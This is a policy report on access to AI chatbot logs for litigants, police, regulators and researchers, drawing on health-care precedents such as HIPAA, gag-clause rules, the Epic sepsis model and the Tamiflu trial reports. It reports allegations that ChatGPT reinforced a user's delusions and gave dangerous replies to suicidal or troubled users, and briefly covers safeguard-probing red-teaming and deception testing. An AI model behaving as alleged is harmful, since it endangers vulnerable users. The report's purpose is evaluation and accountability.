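A family that already has the victim's chatbot conversations can start a lawsuit with the kind of evidence that the New York Times took two years to obtain. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they quote the conversations at length and allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

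OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the family had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both counts could be correct, because a system can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. Someone with the full transcripts can check the order of the messages and see whether the warnings stopped or weakened as the conversations went on. The public has only the passages each side chose to quote.

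The estate of Suzanne Adams had far fewer records. Her son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT about his belief that people were conspiring against him. The estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions. It relied on excerpts from videos he had posted online, and said that OpenAI had refused to provide the full chat history.

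Without that history, the estate could show that ChatGPT had agreed with some of his delusions, but not how often it had challenged them or what it had told him about his mother in the days before her death. He presumably chose which exchanges to post, so they may not be typical.

OpenAI has some good reasons to be cautious about such requests. A victim's family has no obvious claim to the killer's account, and even a user's own relatives may be the people he least wanted to read it. A company also can't easily check who represents an estate. These reasons justify waiting for a court order before releasing the conversations, but not deleting them in the meantime. Once a family reports a death, the company should preserve the account, its filter results and any reviewers' notes.

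### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she then opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company in California, alleging negligence.

On December 3, 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This dispute was about public access, while the Times wanted conversations for its own lawyers and experts. Evidence one side gives the other in discovery often stays confidential, but once a party files it with the court, the public generally has a right to see it. Anyone who wants it sealed must give specific and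 compelling reasons.

Corley found that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given no such reasons. Press reports had already revealed many of the conversations. OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. No person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month.

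OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that restricts companies from disclosing the contents of communications they carry or store for the public. Corley held that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but left open whether it does.

The question matters beyond this case. Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, where a company carries a message from one person to another. With ChatGPT, OpenAI's own system receives the message and writes the reply. That makes OpenAI look more like a recipient, and the Act usually lets recipients disclose messages. But OpenAI also stores years of conversations for its users, much as an email company does.

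If the Act applies, a private litigant generally can't force the company to disclose conversations without the user's consent, and must try to get them from the user instead. If it doesn't apply, litigants can demand them from the company, but users lose an important protection.

Most US states have laws that let an executor obtain a dead person's private messages only if that person had consented. These laws define such messages in terms taken largely from the federal Act, so chatbot conversations that fall outside the definition may be easier for an executor to get.

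Corley allowed only the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which covered tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. She refused to redact passages with possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

The judge ordered OpenAI to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs on December 8, 2026, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. She gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file those under seal. The plaintiffs are also due to file amended complaints on December 8 that quote the conversations at length, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

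After the release, any evaluator will be able to send the shooter's messages to current models and compare the replies. The weapons passages would be especially useful for testing safeguards, but publishing them could help someone plan an attack. The court could let a vetted expert read them in confidence.

The plaintiffs also need the filter's alerts, the reviewers' notes and the company's internal messages, because the conversations don't show why OpenAI closed an account without telling the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

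### Police warrants

US police usually need a search warrant to make a technology company hand over the contents of an account. A judge issues one if there is probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a crime. A warrant is generally faster than discovery and doesn't require the user's consent, but a victim's family can't apply for one.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of the service's hundreds of millions of users.

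Sometimes the company approaches the authorities first. In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI passed the information to local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

Police collect these records to establish what a person did, so they may have no reason to ask which model version replied or whether a filter failed. The records also seldom become public. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases, civil and criminal, over two years. A family that hopes to use the police file in a lawsuit should ask investigators early to request the filter results and model version along with the text.

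### The EU's new product liability rules

Courts in many European countries allow much less discovery than American courts. The revised EU Product Liability Directive will reduce this difference for some injuries. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify, so the rejected loan applicant can't claim under the directive, but a family like the Raines might be able to.

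A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", to the extent necessary and proportionate. The company can ask for measures to protect its trade secrets, and the court can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. According to the directive's recitals, relevant evidence includes documents that the company has to create by compiling existing information. A claimant might therefore obtain a count of similar complaints or filter alerts, which is closer to a failure rate than a single transcript.

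If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant still has to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, although the court also presumes the causal link if the injury is typical of the defect.

The requirement that a claim be plausible protects companies from speculative demands, but it also favours families who already have records of the conversations. The Adams estate might have met it with the posted videos, but parents who know only that their child used a chatbot for hours every night might not be able to.

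Records may also be deleted before a claimant requests them. A claimant normally has three years to sue, but a company that deleted a conversation after 30 days no longer has it "at its disposal". If the deletion was routine and lawful, the company could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything.

According to the recitals, a court should also presume a defect if a product can't log its operation as EU or national law requires. Once the EU AI Act's logging rules take effect, this presumption could help someone injured by a high-risk system that kept no usable record. It won't help someone injured by a general chatbot, which those rules don't cover. That person could still ask the court to presume a defect on the ground that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but would have to show that a defect was likely.

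Companies will probably also argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is not a product defect. According to the directive's recitals, information, such as the content of media files or e-books, is not a product. But software generates a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot's maker decides how that software handles a user in crisis, so a court could reasonably treat a dangerous reply as a malfunction. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

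The presumption helps claimants more than it helps evaluators. A company with damaging logs might prefer to withhold them, accept the presumption and pay the family. The family would receive compensation without learning what happened, and nobody else could find out whether the same fault affects other users.

### Using evidence from lawsuits in an evaluation

Lawsuits can reveal records that researchers could not expect to get by asking. A claimant can obtain a full conversation, the company's internal discussion of it and sworn testimony from its staff. This evidence is well suited to investigating the cause of a single incident. It can also show that a type of failure exists and give evaluators real prompts for testing other models.

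A lawsuit usually can't show how often a failure happens, because people sue only after something has gone wrong and rarely learn how many similar conversations ended safely.

The evidence also arrives late. OpenAI produced a usable version of the Times sample in January 2026, but the newest conversations in it were from November 2024. Many cases never produce public evidence, because the parties settle or the judge seals the records.

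The Times sample is an exception, because the sides chose it to represent ordinary use and it includes conversations in which nothing went wrong. If it were complete and random, an expert could use its 20 million conversations to estimate, to within about 20%, the rate of a failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations. The expert could also measure how often ChatGPT gave bad medical advice or encouraged a delusion. But the publishers received the records under a protective order for a copyright case, so their experts can't pass them to a health researcher. The court could allow the experts to publish failure rates without releasing any conversations, but someone would have to ask, and neither side has much reason to pay for research into harms outside the lawsuit.

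## What health care shows about access to records and outside scrutiny

Hospitals and their software vendors argued over who controls electronic records long before chatbots existed, and lawmakers have settled some questions that remain open for AI logs. Five cases are useful: a vendor's power to lock a hospital out of its data, contracts that stopped clinicians from discussing faulty software, a model that predicts sepsis, the unpublished trials of the flu drug Tamiflu, and a new European system for opening health data to researchers.

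### When the vendor holds the hospital's data

In 2014 a vendor locked a small clinic in Maine out of its patients' electronic records after the clinic could no longer afford the vendor's fees, according to AAPC's *Your Medical Records Vendor Can't Hold Your Records Hostage, OCR Says*. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR* (2016) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance against such lockouts on September 28, 2016.

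HIPAA, the US health privacy law, calls a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital its "business associate". The HHS Office for Civil Rights' guidance *May a business associate of a HIPAA covered entity block or terminate* gives three reasons why the vendor generally may not block the hospital's access to that data. First, using a "kill switch" to win a payment dispute counts as a use of patient data that the privacy rules forbid. Second, the security rules require the vendor to make the data available to the hospital on request. Third, the hospital must give patients copies of their records, which it can't do if the vendor withholds them.

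The hospital also breaks the HIPAA rules itself if it signs a contract that prevents it from ensuring access to its own patient data. The EU AI Act's logging articles have no equivalent rule. They apply only to logs under a company's control, so a contract can leave nobody responsible for a record. Forbidding deployers to sign such contracts would close that gap.

HIPAA still allows a hospital and its vendor to agree that the vendor will destroy the data, or merge them with other data in a way that makes them impossible to return. A hospital can therefore accept zero data retention from an AI provider. If the provider keeps prompts containing patient details for 30 days, the hospital has a good argument for demanding them. The provider could reply that it keeps its abuse-monitoring log for its own purposes and not on the hospital's behalf, and the guidance doesn't address that argument.

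The guidance protects access to patient data, but probably not to most filter results or records of model changes. It also gives outsiders no access. But a hospital that has its data can hire an outside evaluator to assess the quality of its care, and the evaluator has the same privacy duties as any other business associate. A bank has no comparable rule and must negotiate for its copy of the records.

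It is hard to measure what the guidance achieved, because a vendor's threat to cut off a customer usually stays private.

### Contracts that stopped clinicians from discussing faults

Some vendors also restricted what customers could say about their software. NextGen's *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice*, which the vendor addressed to its customers, acknowledges that some companies were known to have "gag clauses". In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that vendors let clinicians share information about safety problems, including screenshots. Congress addressed these restrictions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the detailed rules followed in 2020.

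The rules apply to developers whose products the government has certified. eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, forbids these developers to restrict communication about six subjects:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health data
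- how people have used it

The strongest protection covers reports to authorities. Suppose a nurse finds that the software sometimes shows one patient's dose in another patient's record. She can report this to a government agency or a patient safety organisation and include the vendor's confidential information, even if the contract forbids it.

If she wants to show the fault at a conference, the vendor can require her to leave the screenshots unaltered and use only as many as she needs. It can also restrict information about parts of the software that users don't see, and protect its intellectual property as long as the restriction is no broader than necessary. ONC (2022), the HHS office that runs the certification programme, confirms in a fact sheet that protected communications include screenshots and video.

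Until they amended contracts that broke the rules, developers had to tell customers every year that they would not enforce the offending terms. ModMed made this promise in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*. These notices are evidence that vendors formally gave up the clauses, but not that clinicians now report more faults. The rules appear to have survived the deregulation of October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) lists changes to five conditions that developers must meet, but not to the one on communications.

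This precedent applies to AI better than most, because a ban on gag clauses works without exposing any customer's data. It also helps small customers, who can't negotiate a right to publish. A similar ban for AI services would let a bank publicly describe bad loan advice. But if the ban copied health care's exception for parts that users don't see, the provider could still forbid the bank to disclose a filter score. Even in health care, the ban may not cover a separate AI tool, because certification is voluntary and the tool's developer may not have sought it.

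### A ban on blocking that took years to enforce

The Cures Act also bans "information blocking". ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines this as a practice that is likely to stop people from obtaining, sharing or using electronic health information, to make this harder for them, or to discourage them significantly from trying. Practices that the law requires are exempt, as are some that protect privacy or security.

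Networks that exchange health data and developers of certified software face fines of up to $1 million per violation of the information blocking rule. Doctors and hospitals can lose Medicare income instead. According to McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement "crackdown"*, health care providers break the rule only if they know that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with access.

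The ban took effect on April 5, 2021, but the HHS inspector general could not fine anyone until September 2023. McDermott notes that when HHS announced a crackdown in September 2025, the inspector general had still not made public any investigation or penalty. *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman and Franco, 2026) dates the first enforcement step to February 2026, when ONC said it was sending notices to developers suspected of breaking the rules. By then people had submitted nearly 1,600 complaints.

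A notice is an early step. Healthcare Dive reports that a developer can respond to it and, if ONC still finds a violation, agree on a plan to correct it. ONC withdraws certification only if the developer fails to follow the plan. HHS-OIG's *Information Blocking* describes a separate process for fines, in which HHS-OIG prioritizes cases that harmed patients, lasted a long time or involved actual knowledge of the offence.

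*10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that ONC had logged 2,450 possible claims of information blocking by October 2026. The article attributes much of the problem in medical practices to old habits, such as holding back laboratory results until a doctor has approved them. AI logs can also go missing for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer leaving a storage setting at its default.

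Information blocking may be declining. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, covers a survey in which fewer exchanges reported it, although ONC said that some companies could still be doing it frequently. The threat of penalties and better technology for exchanging data may both have contributed. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC put off decisions on information blocking when it issued its October 2026 rule, so the rules may change again.

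For AI logs, the delay in enforcement matters more than the size of the fines, because a provider may delete the logs after 30 days. Hospital records usually survive five years of weak enforcement because hospitals have to keep them anyway. The definition of electronic health information is also narrow. It covers records that hospitals use to make decisions about patients, so it would include a signed clinical note but probably not the model's discarded draft or the result of a safety filter.

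### How a hospital checked a vendor's sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them of it. In 2018 Epic, a large US vendor of health record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

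The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. The AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 180 patients, but only about 23 of them would develop it.

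Epic disputed the findings. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Each hospital does have to choose its own threshold, but a higher one would also miss more cases, and the choice doesn't affect the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold.

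Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but at the study's alert threshold, the hospital would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 stays for each of those patients.

The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which an outsider could not have learned from the two AUC figures alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

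The study was possible because the hospital held both the predictions and the outcomes. Epic's software had stored its predictions in the hospital's database, alongside test results, prescriptions and diagnoses. Because the researchers needed neither the model's formula nor any records from Epic, they could publish a result that Epic disliked.

Other hospitals could do the same. The systematic review pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not determine how well the model would work there from any other single hospital's figure, including Michigan's.

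In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The first version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two versions on the same patients.

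| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time the results broadly supported Epic's reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as the source for those figures, so another hospital could hardly have checked how Epic obtained them.

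The local records also showed that hospitals needed different alert thresholds, which an average would hide. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

On Epic's advice, the analysis also left out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%. No warning system has much time to help such patients, but hospitals planning care should know that the 60% figure excludes them.

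Each health system analysed its own data, and the researchers then compared the results without sharing any patient records. Banks using the same loan model could work this way. One evaluator could write the analysis, and each bank could run it on its own log and share only the failure counts.

A bank, however, would have more trouble checking its model's predictions against outcomes, because it never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. A hospital normally finds out whether a patient develops sepsis, whatever the model predicted. The sepsis model also produces a single number that is easy to compare with a diagnosis, whereas an evaluator of a chatbot must first decide what counts as a bad answer.

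Hospitals now have less information from vendors to compare with their own results. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that ONC had required developers of certified software to provide details of predictive models supplied with it, which officials called a "model card". *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the cards described the training data and how the model had performed for different groups. The October 2026 rule removed this requirement, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of these models.

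The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. A university hospital can partly make up for losing the cards by testing the model itself, but this will be much harder for a small rural hospital with few sepsis cases and no statisticians.

### What the full Tamiflu reports changed

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the drug oseltamivir, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications of flu. The UK alone spent more than £400 million on it. A 2006 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. That conclusion relied on a 2003 article combining ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had been published in full in journals.

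In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the reviewers had never seen the other eight trials. The reviewers asked the article's authors, and then Roche, for the data. Roche promised the full clinical study reports but at first released only parts of them. These reports describe a trial's methods, changes of plan, results and harms in far more detail than a journal article does. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had received reports when it assessed the drug, supplied more than 20,000 pages in 2011. In 2013 Roche agreed to release the complete reports.

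Jefferson and colleagues published the new Cochrane review in April 2014, based on the reports of 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions. The drug appeared to reduce pneumonia in trials that relied on unverified reports of the illness, but not in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. For about every 22 people who took the drug, one extra person vomited.

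Researchers still disagreed after the full reports became available. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by a grant from Roche, analysed individual patient data from nine trials and found fewer hospital admissions among treated people with confirmed flu. Jefferson and colleagues had analysed everyone treated for flu-like illness, which is closer to how doctors prescribe the drug when they have no test result. Readers could now see that the two teams disagreed about whom to count, which they could not have learned from the journal articles alone.

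In October 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. It published the first ones in 2016, suspended most of the work in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023. Companies can ask to black out commercially confidential passages and must protect patients' identities. In January 2020, in a case about a request for documents, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that wants a report kept secret must explain specifically how releasing it would harm the company.

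Getting the Tamiflu reports took more than four years, but the reports still existed by then. AI logs would be gone after a delay that long, and the inquiry could not continue. The EMA also had its own copies of the Tamiflu reports because companies must submit evidence before they can sell a drug. Companies don't have to submit deployment logs before selling a chatbot, and the AI Office must keep much of what it collects confidential.

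The clinical study report is nevertheless a useful example for AI companies, because it gives more detail than a short article but less than the raw records. A company that publishes a failure rate could file a full report with a regulator, giving the sampling plan, every exclusion, the definition of failure and the results for each model version. Outsiders could then check the reasoning without reading anyone's conversations, though they would still have to trust the counts.

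### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The EU has since designed a system to give researchers access to the records themselves. The European Health Data Space Regulation entered into force on March 26, 2025. Most of its rules on research access apply from March 26, 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genetic and clinical trial data, apply from March 26, 2031.

Each member state must set up a health data access body, which decides who may use the data. The process works like this:

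1. Organisations that hold health data, such as hospitals, describe their datasets in a public catalogue.
2. A researcher applies to the access body, stating the purpose and the data needed.
3. The access body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more.
4. If it grants a permit, the organisation must supply the data, usually within another three months.
5. The researcher analyses them in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system, and can take away only results that identify nobody.

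The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data to market products, set insurance premiums or make other decisions that harm the people concerned. Patients can opt out, although member states may override this for some important public purposes. Researchers must normally publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

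The system addresses two of the main objections to sharing logs. Researchers can study sensitive records without taking a copy, and a public body decides who gets access, which is much better than letting the company choose its own evaluators. A company can still ask for protection of its trade secrets, and the public body may refuse a researcher's request if no safeguard would be enough.

Researchers have complained about fees and delays at Findata, a similar permit authority that Finland has run since 2020. Opt-outs also leave some records missing, which can bias the results.

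No one has yet used the EU-wide system to evaluate an AI tool, and it may not cover the most interesting records. It clearly covers a hospital's patient files. A company that makes a health product can also be a data holder, but usually only for data it controls. If the company processes data only on a hospital's behalf, researchers have to rely on whatever the hospital kept. The rules probably don't cover a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, because its maker doesn't design it for health care.

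A permit also doesn't preserve any logs. Even without an extension, a researcher could wait six months for data, and a provider that keeps logs for only 30 days would have deleted them five months earlier. A permit system for AI logs would need a rule requiring providers to keep logs, or an order to keep a random sample from the day someone applies.

### AI tools that write clinical notes

Many doctors now use a tool to draft clinical notes. An app records the consultation, software turns the speech into text, and a language model writes a draft, which the doctor edits and signs. The signed note becomes part of the patient's record, but the earlier versions may not.

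| Record | What an evaluator could learn from it | What typically happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or transcript | Whether the draft invented or left out something | The vendor deletes it at once or after a set period |
| Draft note | What the model wrote | It depends on the product and contract |
| Doctor's edits | Which errors doctors catch | They are lost if only the signed note remains |
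| Signed note | What entered the patient's record | The hospital keeps it for years |
| Time spent on the note | Whether the tool saves work | The hospital's software usually logs it |

Practices for keeping audio recordings vary. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose transcription tool used a speech recogniser based on OpenAI's Whisper, erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons". Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes invented whole sentences, and without the recording nobody could check a disputed transcript against what the patient had said.

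A lawsuit that a patient filed in November 2025 against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, raises the opposite concern. It alleges that the group recorded consultations with a tool made by Abridge without proper consent, and that Abridge kept the audio for about 30 days. It also alleges that some of the signed notes falsely stated that patients had agreed to be recorded.

A 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles shows how the surviving records limit what a hospital can find out. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to Nabla's tool, Microsoft's tool or neither. They could measure precisely how long doctors spent on notes because the hospital's software logged it. Doctors given Nabla's tool spent about 10% less time than the comparison group, while the effect of Microsoft's was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers relied on surveys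 to assess accuracy, and doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors. Such surveys are a weak measure of errors because they leave out every mistake the doctors didn't notice.

Hospitals have good reasons not to keep every recording. Patients mention relatives, crimes and affairs, and a lawyer could demand the audio years later. But a hospital could keep recordings from a random sample of patients who agree to it, along with the drafts and signed notes, long enough for reviewers to compare them. If reviewers found no serious invention in 300 such notes, they could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that the rate is below about 1% among patients like those who agreed.

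A trial in Kenya suggests how much a health provider can learn when it keeps both the AI's output and the clinical record. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' decisions during visits. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI staff took part in the study, so it was not independent, but Penda held the records another evaluator would need to check it.

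Hospitals don't always use the records they hold. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. The survey mostly predates note-writing tools, which are harder to test than risk scores.

### Health chatbots, and where the comparison fails

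A hospital can't evaluate a chatbot that its patients use at home, because it has no record of the conversations. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health every week. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to such services, since the company isn't acting for a hospital or insurer. The law protects a patient's description of her symptoms in the hospital's own messaging system, but usually not the same words typed into a consumer chatbot.

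A patient record has a recognised subject, the patient, and a recognised custodian, the hospital or practice. The custodian must keep the record for years, and the law determines who may see it. Identifiers link the record to test results and later treatment. Doctors write notes knowing that colleagues and auditors may read them.

Chatbot logs often lack all of this. The user may have no account, or an account in a false name. A woman who asks about her father's dementia discloses his medical history, and he can't consent or opt out because he doesn't know the conversation exists. The company that holds the log usually has no duty to keep it, and seldom learns what happened after the conversation. A permit system built around patients and hospitals would therefore need new rules on basic questions, such as who may object to the use of a conversation about someone other than the user.

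Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, suggest allowing more data gathering and sharing for AI that is used by industry and doesn't affect people directly. For consumer products, they favour less monitoring and more field tests of how people interact with the system. They also warn that government scanning of private chats would limit political freedom, a danger that is much smaller with a hospital's infection statistics.

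Their division is useful, but many workplace systems affect people directly. The bank's loan assistant is more like a hospital tool than a chatbot. Its work concerns an identifiable applicant, the bank already has to keep her loan file, and the file records the final decision. Lawmakers could adapt the health care rules to such a system fairly easily by forbidding vendors to block the bank's access, voiding gag clauses, and letting researchers apply to study the files in a secure environment. For someone's personal conversation with ChatGPT, only the ban on gag clauses would work without much change.

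## How outside evaluators and researchers get access

Researchers who study AI systems usually have to open an ordinary account or negotiate with the company that runs the system. Starting in 2029, health researchers in the EU will be able to ask a public body for hospital records. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a route closer to the health route, but only for the largest online platforms and search engines.

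| Route | Who grants access | What the outsider sees | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The company, to anyone who accepts its terms | The product's answers | Nobody | The researcher |
| Negotiated testing | The company, by contract | Often an unreleased model, sometimes with its reasoning | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | METR, with no company veto |
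| Assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Whatever the scope covers, on site | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessor, after any delay OpenAI requests |
| Questions that Anthropic runs for researchers | Anthropic | Summaries and totals from real conversations | Anthropic reviews the questions in advance | The researchers |
| DSA, Article 40 | A national regulator | Data relevant to large-scale risks in the EU | The company can ask the regulator to change the request | The researcher, who must publish |

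### Ordinary accounts and the safe harbour

With an ordinary account, a researcher can test the product that customers use and publish the results without asking the company. The main risk is losing the account. Companies' terms usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants to make one, so the company's filters can't reliably tell them apart.

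A company can end a study partway through by suspending the researcher's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen's account while he was documenting that the generator could produce near copies of film stills.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts for doing so. Because criminals could pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a proper appeal against suspensions.

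Companies have only partly adopted this proposal. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as finding a way into another user's account. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, but left the scope vague. Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers with embarrassing results could not be sure they would be protected if they published. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. It is unclear which of the largest model developers have adopted it.

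Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. They did not get it in 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account suspensions rather than from that law. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to introduce safe harbours that protect only auditors who follow established good practice. That condition would make the protection harder to abuse, but it would also exclude people like Southen, who found the fault without being an auditor.

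A safe harbour protects the researcher's right to send messages. It doesn't give the researcher any record of what other users sent or received.

### Negotiated testing and the proposed access levels

Companies that want outside testing before a release usually arrange it by contract. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before answering. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every negotiated evaluation should include such a statement, because without one readers can't know whether missing information affects the conclusions.

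Testers often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The paper proposes three access levels so that companies and evaluators can say plainly what they are offering or asking for:

- AL1 lets the evaluator query the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. This might suit a minor update.
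- AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log probabilities, and substantial information about it. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". It doesn't say concretely what any of these involves. The paper matches these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, so an evaluator offered only an ordinary API account could use the levels to argue for more access.

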